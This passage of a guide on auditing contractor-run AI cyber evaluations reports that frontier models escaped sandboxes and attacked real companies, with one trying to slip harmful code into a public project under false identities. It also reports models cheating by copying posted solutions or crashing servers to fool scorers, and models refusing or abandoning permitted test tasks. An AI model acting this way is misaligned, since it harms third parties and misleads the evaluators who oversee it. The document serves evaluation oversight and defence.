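Other developers had the same trouble with the same contractor. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quoted OpenAI as saying that its model had attacked a real website with the same name as an invented target. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that Meta had confirmed its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. In September, Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems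 in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because they caused the companies no harm.

DSIT hired Irregular in 2024, when the firm was called Pattern Labs. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* gives the old name, and SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) confirms it. None of these accounts connects the incidents with the British contract, under which the firm supplied test questions and advice. But an institute can't assume that a contractor has its network settings right just because its customers include governments and leading AI developers.

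A simple check before the first run would probably have caught all of the Irregular cases. Somebody opens each sandbox and tries to reach an outside address by every available route, which should fail if the test is supposed to be offline. Anthropic also lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. The check takes minutes and needs no access to the model, so it fits even within the 48 to 72 hours Irregular says it usually has to complete its evaluations.

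But the person who makes the check must know what result to expect. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, leaving ambiguities about how the tests, which typically had internet access, were meant to run. An engineer who believes that a test needs the internet will see nothing wrong with an open connection. The contract should state the intended network setting for each item, and both parties should sign off on the result of the check.

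Checking whether invented names were already in use would have helped in some of the cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally searches for existing companies or websites before it invents a company name, but overlooked one little-known domain. The firm now recommends repeating the search before each run, because people constantly register new domains. Name checks wouldn't have prevented the incident in which Anthropic's model published software, because that incident didn't involve a shared name.

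Running a scripted solution to each item shortly before the test can also show whether its target is reachable. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model began looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether the target was down or the model merely failed to find it. If the target was down, this check would have exposed the fault.

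Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read 100 transcripts at random would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of seeing any of them. Irregular adds that the trouble usually began late, often hundreds of turns into a run. Automatic alarms are also difficult to use, because security software treats most of the behaviour in a cyber test as an attack. Checking where the traffic goes is easier, because any connection from an offline test to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do.

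### The institute's own platform can fail too

An institute can also have a serious incident when it runs tests on its own systems, as AISI did in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times, with seven models and two simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

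AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Testing whether the connection was open would therefore not have revealed a problem. The right control would have been to block every address except those on a permitted list. AISI already used such fine-grained controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests.

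AISI's instructions to the models also had faults. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge. Trying to solve the challenge from the prompt alone, as in the acceptance test for the invented items, could have revealed that error. It wouldn't have prevented all the misbehavior, because some models misbehaved even with correct instructions. Pinsent Masons noted in a summary of AISI's technical report that nobody had told the models what they were forbidden to do online.

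The incident also shows how an open connection can make a score unreliable. One model left public messages and accounts that later runs found and used. If that happened in the invented case, the five attempts at an item would no longer be independent, and the fifth might succeed partly because of work done in the second. An analyst who treated the 200 runs as independent trials would get the wrong margin of error.

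Still, AISI had one clear advantage over Irregular's clients: it controlled the test environment. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour it had stopped every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI could then go through all 122 runs and publish a count. The problem had gone on for up to three days, and AISI concedes that it was found through general security monitoring, not monitoring designed for the test. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run.

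Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, but Meta learned of its case from Irregular, as Gold reported. Outsiders had less information. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the flaw had affected other customers. The firm's later account gave no total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The companies' accounts are also hard to reconcile, since Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios.

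An institute that lets a contractor run tests on the contractor's own systems should at least have a right to the network logs and require the contractor to report any contact with an outside system by a deadline, perhaps within 24 hours. The deadline should apply even if the contractor discovers the fault while working for another client. Irregular delayed its account until the affected customers had commented publicly. That was considerate to the developers, but a government waiting to use the same test environment would have wanted to know sooner.

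### Who may read the transcripts

Even if the tests ran properly and every log exists, the institute may not be allowed to read the logs, for reasons that have little to do with the contractor's honesty.

A developer may give access to an unreleased model only to named people who have signed a confidentiality agreement. If the agreement is between the developer and the contractor, the contractor may break it by sending transcripts to the institute, even though the institute paid for the test. The easiest solution is for the institute to join the agreement before testing begins. Irregular similarly concluded from its incidents that organisations should agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts.

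In chemistry and biology, the transcripts can be dangerous. If a model successfully answers a question about making a toxin, the transcript contains, word for word, information the institute wants to keep from spreading. Failed runs are generally safer, but a long plan with a single mistake may need only a small correction to work.

Private test items lose their value if they leak, and each additional person who can read them adds to that risk. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read them too, because each item is sent there as a prompt. Wherever the tests run, an institute with expensive private items needs the developer to promise not to keep them or train on them.

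Developers may also withhold the model's reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before they act, which can be the most informative part of the transcript. In the four runs that reached a company's database, Anthropic could see from the reasoning that the model had eventually recognised the target as real and carried on. A reviewer who saw only the commands and their output could not have distinguished this from an honest mistake.

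In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the power to evaluate general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's tender notice, the article covers both checks that developers comply with the Act and investigations of systemic risks at EU level. The notice does not set out which of the contractors' staff may use a model or read its logs, so the Commission and its contractors need to settle that before a test begins. Biology transcripts are hazardous to share even when the AI Office has the right to evaluate the model.

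Institutes can use three practical arrangements to let people check sensitive logs, and each costs something:

- **A secure reading room.** Reviewers read the transcripts on a machine from which they can't copy anything, either on site or through a locked-down remote connection. Nothing leaves the room, but reviewers can't use their own scanners unless somebody installs them there first. If the analyst in the invented case has to travel to the contractor's office, she may lose two of her ten days on the way.
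- **Redacted logs.** The contractor removes the sensitive passages and sends the rest. At 15 minutes for each transcript (an assumption), 200 transcripts take 50 hours. The contractor also decides what to hide, so the institute should compare a few redacted transcripts with the originals. Redaction can make re-scoring impossible if it removes the secret string that the scorer looks for. Replacing the string with the same placeholder everywhere avoids this.
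- **Cleared reviewers.** A few people with security clearance and a signed agreement see everything. They can do the most thorough job, but vetting may take longer than the ten days, so the institute has to arrange it in advance. Specialists in fields like virology are also scarce, and some of them will already work for the contractor or the developer.

Developers and institutes have begun to use versions of these. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of one incident and withheld others to protect the organisations affected. It also discussed a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and get some access to the models. AISI planned to have METR review AISI's own incident. METR also has a loss-of-control contract with the European Commission, so one non-profit may check a developer and an institute while working for another institute. Plans for embedded evaluators, outside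 testers who work inside a developer, would draw on the same small group.

For the 40 invented items, the institute could let the contractor keep its scaffold and sandboxes on its own machines, route every call through the institute's gateway, and check the network settings with the contractor before the first run. Everyone on the institute's team could see the settings, number of calls, errors and scores, none of which reveals how to attack anything. Two cleared specialists could read the full transcripts. This would cost more than accepting a folder of logs, and the developer might object to the gateway. If the developer objects, the institute should ask it for a count of the contractor's calls before accepting 200 runs as the full number.

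## Checking the numbers from the log files

In the invented case, an analyst can check the reported 60 successes against the contractor's Inspect log in about a day. AISI has documented Inspect's logs in detail, but no institute is known to have published a procedure for auditing a contractor's logs. The procedure below is therefore inferred from how the software works.

### What an Inspect log contains

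A log can grow to several gigabytes, but according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the analyst can open just the header, which holds the settings and total scores, and load the individual runs later. The table below groups the fields that UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists. Tokens are the word fragments that developers count to measure and bill model use.

| Part of the log | What it holds | What the analyst can check |
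|---|---|---|
| Status | "Started", "success", "cancelled" or "error" | Whether the evaluation reached its end |
| Evaluation settings | Test items, model, code version, software packages, limits, attempts per item | Whether the contractor ran the agreed test on the agreed model |
| Plan | The steps of the scaffold and their settings | Whether the model had the agreed scaffold |
| Results | Planned and completed runs, total scores | Whether the report repeats Inspect's own figure |
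| Statistics | Start and end times, tokens used by each model | Whether the amount of use fits the number of runs |
| Error | The fault that stopped the evaluation, if one did | Why a log is incomplete |
| Individual runs | Instructions, messages, tool calls, score, errors, retries, any limit that ended the run | Whether the totals follow from the runs |
| Updates | Changes to the settings during the evaluation, and to the log's labels afterwards | Who made a recorded change, and when |

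A status of "success" means only that the evaluation finished. The model may have done badly, and some runs may have failed. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first run with an error, but according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the contractor can set a tolerance, for example 10% of runs. With that setting, an evaluation with 12 errors in 200 runs would still end in "success". A tolerance is reasonable in a long test, where one crashed container could otherwise waste a night's work, but the analyst then has to check for errors herself.

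A crashed evaluation can also end up with the status "success". If some runs hang and the contractor has to kill the program, the contractor can recover the log and have Inspect mark the hung runs as stopped by the operator. Inspect can then change the status to "success" once every expected run has some outcome.

### Matching the log to the agreed test

The analyst starts with the code. Most software teams store their code in git, which gives each saved version a unique identifier. Inspect records that identifier in the log, along with a field called "dirty" that shows whether the folder contained unsaved changes or extra files. If the identifier matches the agreed version but the folder was dirty, the contractor may have altered the scaffold after saving that version. However, Inspect saves its logs in the working folder by default, and those files could trigger the flag themselves, so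 the analyst should ask the contractor for a list of the differences.

To compare the settings, she can use the export command in UK AISI's *inspect log* to write the configurations of the acceptance test and the final evaluation to two short text files. Any ordinary comparison tool will show the lines that differ. She should also check the list of changes made during the evaluation, because the main settings in the log are those from the start. If the contractor raised a time limit halfway through, the new limit appears only in that list and in the runs it affected.

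Confirming which model was tested is harder. The settings contain the name the contractor requested, but a developer can replace an unreleased model with a newer version under the same name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a framework for auditing AI agents that addresses this by recording both the requested name and the name the provider reports. An analyst with an Inspect log can look for the reported name in the raw responses, but by default Inspect keeps raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. If the developer changed the model on the second day of testing, the log might have no raw record of the new version.

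The contract should therefore require the option `--log-model-api`, which keeps every call, because nobody can add missing records afterwards. It should also prohibit the setting that turns off detailed logging of individual runs, because the institute cannot recompute the numbers without those details.

Checking request identifiers takes less work. Since version 0.3.277, dated 6 October 2026 in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect has logged the provider's own identifier for each request even when it doesn't keep the raw call. The analyst can pick 20 of these identifiers from different days and ask the developer which version of the model answered each request. The feature covers OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, but the documented list doesn't include Google, and batched requests aren't covered. A contractor still using a version of Inspect from the summer won't have the feature.

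Two smaller fields are also worth checking. One gives the web address where Inspect sent the calls, if the contractor changed it from the default. If the contract requires the institute's gateway, this field should show the gateway's address. The other lists "fallbacks", cases in which a second model answered in place of the first. If an older model with weaker safeguards answered some of the requests, the 30% partly measures that older model.

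### Counting the runs

A reviewer who counts the runs can misread Inspect's totals, because "sample" in the field names sometimes means a run and sometimes an item. `total_samples` is the number of planned runs, so it should be 200. `completed_samples` is the number of runs that finished without an error. But Inspect counts `scored_samples` after combining the five attempts at each item into one score, so here it would normally be 40.

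That last count can hide missing attempts. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of an item with one successful attempt and one that the scorer couldn't judge. Inspect drops the second attempt, gives the item full marks, and reports one scored item and no unscored ones. In the invented case, 12 attempts could be missing from 12 different items and the summary would still show 40 scored items and none unscored.

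A short script solves the problem by building a grid with a row for each of the 40 items and a column for each attempt. Each of the 200 cells holds one outcome: success, failure, error, unscored or missing. The analyst takes the row names from the identifiers that the contractor delivered with the test, not from the log. If the contractor removed five items before starting, Inspect would have planned 175 runs and completed 175, so the log would look complete.

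She should mark two kinds of failure separately: runs that reached a limit on time, turns or tokens, and runs in which the model refused to continue or the developer's safety filter blocked its answer. Inspect doesn't treat a refusal as an error by default, so it scores the run, usually as a failure. If 50 of the 140 failures were refusals, the institute would have learned something about the model's safeguards from those runs, but little about its skill.

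### What errors do to the headline figure

Whether an error counts as a failure depends on settings that rarely appear in a report. UK AISI gives an example with four items. The model gets the first right and the second wrong. The scorer crashes on the third, and on the fourth a judging model gives a verdict that Inspect can't parse. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two items. If the third item had instead crashed while the model was still working, the contractor could have set Inspect to score it anyway, and a failing score would have lowered the accuracy to about 33%.

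In the invented case, suppose that 12 of the 140 failed runs ended in an error and the contractor left them out. The success rate would then be 31.9% (60 of 188 runs) instead of 30%. If the parties agreed beforehand to count such runs as failures, the analyst only needs to correct the figure.

If they didn't agree on how to count the 12 runs, she has to consider how those runs could have turned out. A sandbox crash in the third minute isn't evidence of what the model can do. The model would have 60 successes in 200 runs (30%) if it had failed all 12, and 72 (36%) if it had succeeded in all of them. An honest summary would therefore put the success rate over the planned runs between 30% and 36%, and the transcripts may narrow that range.

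Inspect's own headline figure may match none of these. By default it averages the attempts at each item and then averages the items, while 60 out of 188 pools all the runs. The two methods agree when every item has five scored attempts. With 12 attempts missing, they can differ:

- If the model solved 12 items every time and never solved the other 28, and the missing attempts come from 12 different unsolved items, those items still score zero. Inspect reports 30%.
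- If the model solved 20 items twice and 20 items once, and the missing attempts come from 12 of the items it solved twice, each of those 12 rises from two in five to two in four. Inspect reports 33%.

Both figures are based on the assumption that Inspect treats attempts with errors the same way as unscored ones. A gap of a point or two between the report and the log may therefore come from a difference in method rather than a mistake, so the contract should specify the method.

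Retries can raise the score without leaving a gap in the grid. A contractor can set Inspect to repeat a run that ends in an error, and the log then holds the final attempt's score and a list of the earlier errors. UK AISI warns that this can distort results if certain kinds of run crash more often, because those runs get extra chances. Suppose the model would succeed in 60 of 200 runs (30%), but a bug crashes 28 of the 140 runs that would have failed. Inspect repeats those 28, about eight succeed at the same 30% rate, and the contractor reports 34%. AISI advises evaluators to compare the retried runs with the rest, which the analyst can do using the list of errors in each run.

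### Re-scoring with the institute's own scorer

So far the analyst has relied on the contractor's verdict for each run. Re-scoring can test those verdicts. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* describes a typical fault, in which a scorer treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. In a cyber item, a scorer might reject the correct secret string because the model put it in quotation marks.

Re-scoring works well when the log contains everything the scorer needs, such as the submitted string. If the score depends on the state of the sandbox, for instance whether the model changed a file on the server, that state may no longer exist. The institute can then check the scorer's code, but it needs a re-run to check the rest.

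The command for re-scoring also carries a security risk. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, it executes code that the log names and uses the model address recorded there. As UK AISI puts it, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The log may, for example, point to a Python file from the contractor's package, which Inspect would run with the analyst's access rights. If a judging model does the scoring, Inspect could send confidential transcripts to an address the institute didn't choose. This could happen even if the contractor is honest, because an intruder on its systems could have altered the log.

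Viewing a log or recomputing its totals is safer. But before version 0.3.286, which AISI released on 28 October 2026, Inspect could load files named in a log while recomputing its totals. Three days later, version 0.3.287 stopped the re-scoring command from importing a file listed in a log as its scorer. The command still relies on the log in other ways. Specifying the institute's own scorer with `--scorer` avoids the contractor's task file, but Inspect still uses the models listed in the log.

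The analyst should therefore work on a copy of the log, on a machine that holds no passwords and has no network connection. If she needs a judging model, she can allow a connection only to that model's address and specify the model herself. The viewer's `--no-trust-content` option displays everything as plain text without working links.

The version of Inspect affects the scores too. Until September 2026, Inspect's multiple-choice scoring marked correct answers wrong if the model put the letter in bold. Until October, two other built-in scorers could give full marks when the expected answer was effectively empty. UK AISI lists both corrections in the changelog. An analyst who re-scores an older log with the newest version may find differences that the contractor didn't cause.

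She can separate the causes by scoring twice. She first uses the contractor's scorer and version of Inspect, which should reproduce the contractor's verdicts exactly if no judging model is involved. She then uses the institute's scorer and a current version of Inspect. The isolated machine matters most for the first scoring, because the older version of Inspect lacks the latest protections.

Then she compares the verdicts run by run, because matching totals can hide disagreements. The institute's scorer might change five successes to failures and five failures to successes, and still total 60. Ten disagreements in 200 runs would be a reason to distrust one of the scorers, and somebody would have to read those ten transcripts to find out which.

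UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect by default writes new scores to a separate file whose name ends in "-scored". A user can also overwrite the old scores, which removes them from the log. If the contractor delivers a "-scored" file, the analyst should ask for the original.

### Edits and exclusions

Evaluators often have good reasons to change a log, such as a bug in the judging model or a broken item. Inspect has official functions for such changes. When somebody uses them to edit a score, Inspect keeps the old value in a history with the editor's name and any reason given, recalculates the totals and adds an entry to the transcript. It records changes to the log's labels in a separate list.

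UK AISI's reference includes two newer commands for runs that shouldn't count as they stand. `exclude` takes a run out of the totals, and `zero` gives it the score that a scaffold would get by doing nothing. Both record a name and a reason and keep the earlier score, but they rewrite the log file in place, so the contractor may no longer have a copy of the original.

In a few minutes, the analyst can list every score with more than one entry in its history. An empty list is only weak evidence that nobody changed anything, because Inspect also has a general function for saving a log. UK AISI's examples show a user loading a log, editing it and writing it back, which can leave no history of the change. When there is a history, the name in it doesn't prove who made the edit, since the editor can type in any name.

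Exclusions can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. Suppose the institute has told the developer that it will ask for extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 25% of runs. The model solves 12 of the 40 items on all five attempts and never solves the other 28, so its success rate is 30%. The contractor then excludes three of the solved items because it decides they contained a shortcut, which lowers the rate to about 24% (9 of 37 items).

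| Treatment of the three items | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 60 | 200 | 30.0% | Yes |
| Exclude them | 45 | 185 | 24.3% | No |
| Score them as zero | 45 | 200 | 22.5% | No |

The contractor may well be right. If the model found the secret string in a file that should not have been there, those 15 successes aren't evidence of skill. But if it took an unexpected route that a real attacker could also take, they should count, and the developer should explain its safeguards to the institute. The analyst can't tell from the log which of these happened, but can find in it the old scores, the reason for changing them and a list of 15 transcripts to read first. With only 40 items, chance alone could produce a six-point gap, but an institute with a fixed threshold still has to apply it to one of these figures.

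She would have much less evidence if the contractor had deleted the three items and rerun the other 37. The new log would contain 185 runs, no exclusions and no history. Only the agreed list of 40 identifiers would show that items were missing.

### Runs that never reached the institute

A log can't prove that the contractor made no other runs, or that nobody rewrote the file before delivery. Unreported runs can change the result greatly. Suppose the contractor makes ten attempts at each of 40 items instead of five. The model succeeds twice on 20 of the items and four times on the other 20, which is 30% overall. By choosing which five attempts per item to include in the log, the contractor can report any figure from 0% to 60%. Re-scoring would not detect the selection, because every transcript in the file would be genuine and correctly scored.

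Runs can also go missing by accident. Inspect can manage a group of evaluations and restart those that fail, and its `retry_cleanup` option deletes the logs of earlier attempts. Since version 0.3.277 it also deletes interrupted logs those attempts left behind. A contractor that has promised to deliver every log should switch this option off. Inspect keeps the extra data for recovering a crashed evaluation for only three days, so the data will be gone if an institute asks about a crash a week later.

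Three remedies are available, and they protect against different things.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the contractor sends the institute a hash of each log within an hour of finishing a run, the analyst can later confirm that the log she received is the same file. This costs almost nothing, but it doesn't reveal changes made before the contractor sends the hash, or logs whose hashes it never sends.

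Inspect can save its logs to an online storage service such as Amazon S3, so the institute can give the contractor a folder there. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, Inspect normally saves after every ten runs, and an option sends updates every ten seconds. The contractor would then have little time to alter or delete bad results before they are saved. Inspect needs permission to overwrite its own log during an evaluation, so the institute has to set the storage to keep old versions of each file. A contractor could still save the logs from a second evaluation in its own folder, where the institute wouldn't see them.

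Matching request identifiers is a more precise way to compare the logs with the gateway's records or the bill than counting calls. If the gateway or the developer has recorded the same identifiers, a script can list every request that is missing from the logs, with the time at which the contractor made it. Token counts allow a rougher comparison. Until version 0.3.282, released on 19 October 2026, Inspect undercounted usage when one call led to several billed requests, so a log from an earlier version may show fewer tokens than the bill even if the contractor left nothing out.

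No institute is publicly known to require any of these three measures from its contractors. The technical obstacles are small, since AISI has already described a gateway and the storage option is an ordinary feature of Inspect. If an institute can require only one, it should choose the comparison with the gateway or the developer's records, because the other two cover only the logs that the contractor decides to submit.

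## Reading the transcripts for faults and cheating

Suppose the analyst in the invented case has found all 200 runs in the log, re-scored them and got the same 60 successes. The scorer worked as coded. But a model that submitted the right secret string may have broken into the server as intended or copied the string from a web page. She has to read the transcript to find out which.

Failures can mislead her too, for instance if a tool was missing and the model gave up after three commands. Such a mistake makes a dangerous model look harmless, while cheating usually makes a model look more skilled than it is.

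AISI and CAISI have both described how they read the transcripts of their own evaluations, and have written a guide with other evaluators. The steps suggested here for a contractor's transcripts draw on that work, not on a published procedure.

### Failures that had little to do with skill

The most detailed published example comes from UK AISI, which analysed 6,390 transcripts from its private cyber tests. Nine models from two developers, all released between February 2024 and May 2025, each attempted 71 items ten times. The models had five tools, including one for submitting the secret string, with no limit on the number of submissions. A run ended when the model submitted the right string, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If a model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue. The newest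 model from each developer solved 55% of the items at least once.

The team first read a selection of failed runs from ten items. It then took simple measurements, such as each transcript's length and number of tool calls, and used keyword searches and a language model to follow up on its suspicions.

AISI found the worst fault from the counts, in the transcripts of a model it calls B4. About 30% of them were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this in the tool for submitting the string, so the run continued as if it had guessed wrong. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the items it had refused to try.

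A newer model, B5, explicitly refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a notice that the request had broken the developer's usage policy.

Other models gave up without refusing. They declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do next. On a set of unsolved items, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of messages from three older models. Agents were instructed to make a tool call in every turn, but UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two of the nine did so in fewer than half of their turns.

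AISI had set the reasoning models to reason at length before acting, but those from one developer hardly used their reasoning allowance.

UK AISI did not fix these faults and retest the models, so nobody knows how many more items the models would have solved. It also ran its language-model checks on only part of the data and spot-checked the results. The newest models in the study rarely gave up halfway, and today's models may do so even less often. Refusals and policy notices may not become rarer, because developers add safeguards deliberately and may strengthen them as models become more capable.

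In the invented case, the analyst could make the same counts for the 140 failures in an afternoon. She would sort the transcripts by length, then look for runs with few tool calls, dozens of submissions or the same sentence repeated over and over. She could then tell the contractor which runs it needs to explain or repeat, though she couldn't turn any of those failures into successes.

### Successes reached by cheating

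CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for the opposite error. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test item should measure and how its makers built it. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the model obtains information that reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it passes the scorer's checks without doing the task.

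Both occurred in CAISI's cyber tests. Cybench is a public set of 40 items from hacking competitions, and participants have posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded by looking up such a solution, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In another benchmark, CVE-Bench, the model has to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success.

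Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. CAISI found it in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and in 0.1% to 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, depending on the type of cheating. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, partly because several models discovered the same loopholes in the same items. A person confirmed every case, but the tool may have missed others, so these are minimum figures. Failed attempts were far more common. For instance, every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench item, but no guess worked.

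UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's own cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. Because that figure is for attempts, it does not show that cheating has become more common since CAISI's search. AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

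In one of AISI's cases, a faulty item led a model to cheat. AISI had misconfigured the item, which left it with no solution. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. An unsolvable item among the contractor's 40 could therefore provoke cheating as well as lower the score.

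What counts as cheating is not always obvious. A real attacker can succeed by knocking out a server with random data, but the CVE-Bench item was supposed to measure whether the model could exploit a vulnerability, which is a different and scarcer skill. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives new, more precise wording for the benchmark's rules, under which a model fails if it achieves the result without using the vulnerability. CAISI also relaxed an old rule against looking up any further information, because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it.

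Rules of this kind should be in the model's instructions as well as in the contract. Otherwise the developer can reasonably object that the model was never given them.

### Why better test items are not enough

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) generalise from findings like these in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. People use a score to infer what a model can do, how useful it will be in practice, and whether it is safe to deploy. Each inference can be wrong for reasons that a pass or fail mark hides. In one cyber evaluation, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. In another set of tests, a scoring bug had led METR to underestimate a Claude model by 16%.

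Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent, with a database, a policy document and a simulated customer. The benchmark has 50 tasks, and the researchers looked at how often each of 13 models would succeed on all five attempts at a task. They used the transcripts to find faults in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

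However, the search was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The researchers began with tasks that almost every model failed and skipped any run that the benchmark had marked as a success, so they would have missed a task that was unintentionally too easy. Half the tasks did have faults, but 40.0% may overestimate what the models can do.

The transcripts also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models had roughly equal scores.

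Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests wouldn't remove the need to read transcripts, because even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and models more capable. Experience with public benchmarks supports this, since experts had vetted both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before anyone found the faults. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that build transcript tools, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but AISI's and CAISI's findings also support it.

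### Building a scanner

Reading all 200 transcripts at half an hour each would take 100 hours, and scanners can reduce that time. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a scanner. People at AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations wrote the guide together. They use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs on top of Inspect. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it helped to shape the tool's features.

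Their example resembles the invented case. A model attempted the 40 Cybench items ten times each, and its score was lower than they expected. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Ask a question.** Theirs was whether they could trust the result.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They collected the transcripts in one database, gave them consistent labels and checked that each model had the same number of runs. They also removed incomplete runs. An analyst who audits a contractor should keep those, because a crash may be the fault she is looking for.
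3. **Read some transcripts.** Good candidates are very short successes, runs that nearly reached a limit, and items on which the result changed from one attempt to the next. A model that solves hard items and fails easy ones also deserves a look. In their sample, the model sometimes declined a step as too dangerous.
4. **Define the fault.** They narrowed the question to whether the model had refused, and listed what a refusal looks like.
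5. **Write the scanner.** A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals in other words. They replaced it with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal.
6. **Compare it with human labels.** A researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand, and Scout showed where the scanner disagreed.
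7. **Use the results.** An evaluator can run the affected items again, repair the test, or analyse which items provoke refusals.

In practice, people go back and forth between the last few steps. Dubois and colleagues found early on that the language model sometimes began solving the cyber task instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions.

For faults with a standard wording, a keyword scanner is enough. This one, adapted to the invented case, searches the output of the model's tools for two common error messages:

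```python
from inspect_scout import grep_scanner, scanner

@scanner(messages=["tool"])
def broken_tools():
    return grep_scanner(["command not found", "permission denied"])
```

The command `scout scan scanner.py -T ./logs --limit 10` tries the scanner on ten transcripts, which is a quick way to find out whether it flags the wrong things. For example, it might flag "Permission denied", which is ordinary when someone is trying to break into a server. Scout also has some ready-made scanners. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions scanners for refusals, for calls to tools that don't exist, and for signs that a model has identified its task as a test.

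Scanning for cheating is harder because the scanner has to recognise solutions that nobody anticipated. CAISI began with overly broad scanners that flagged any internet search, or any success that differed from the expected solution, and had people sort out the false alarms. It got more reliable results by combining the verdicts of several language models. Giving the scanner the intended solution also helped a great deal. In the invented case, the institute would already have these solutions if its contract required one for each item as part of the acceptance test.

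Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is an alternative to Scout. Kirgis and colleagues used it for the airline benchmark. They described the fault in plain language, and two language models labelled the transcripts and cited their evidence. An institute that receives Inspect logs will probably find Scout more convenient. Docent could still be useful for a second opinion, because the transcripts on which two scanners disagree are good ones for people to read.

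Scanning costs little compared with specialists' time. UK AISI paid about £30 to run one scanner over 90 long transcripts, with a separate query for every message the model wrote. It had first tried giving the scanner whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. At that rate, using one scanner on the contractor's 200 runs would cost about £67.

### How far to trust a scanner

Precision and recall measure a scanner's errors. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the fault, and recall is the share of faulty transcripts that the scanner flags. Evaluators often combine them into the F1 score, which is 1 when both are perfect.

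Dubois and colleagues report a near-perfect F1 score of 0.998 for refusals on 400 labelled samples. They name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attribute the score to Claude Sonnet 4. While checking the results, they noticed that some models abandoned the task and blamed the test environment. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the same labelled set again. A fresh set would have been a better test, because a scanner adjusted to one set of examples may do worse on others.

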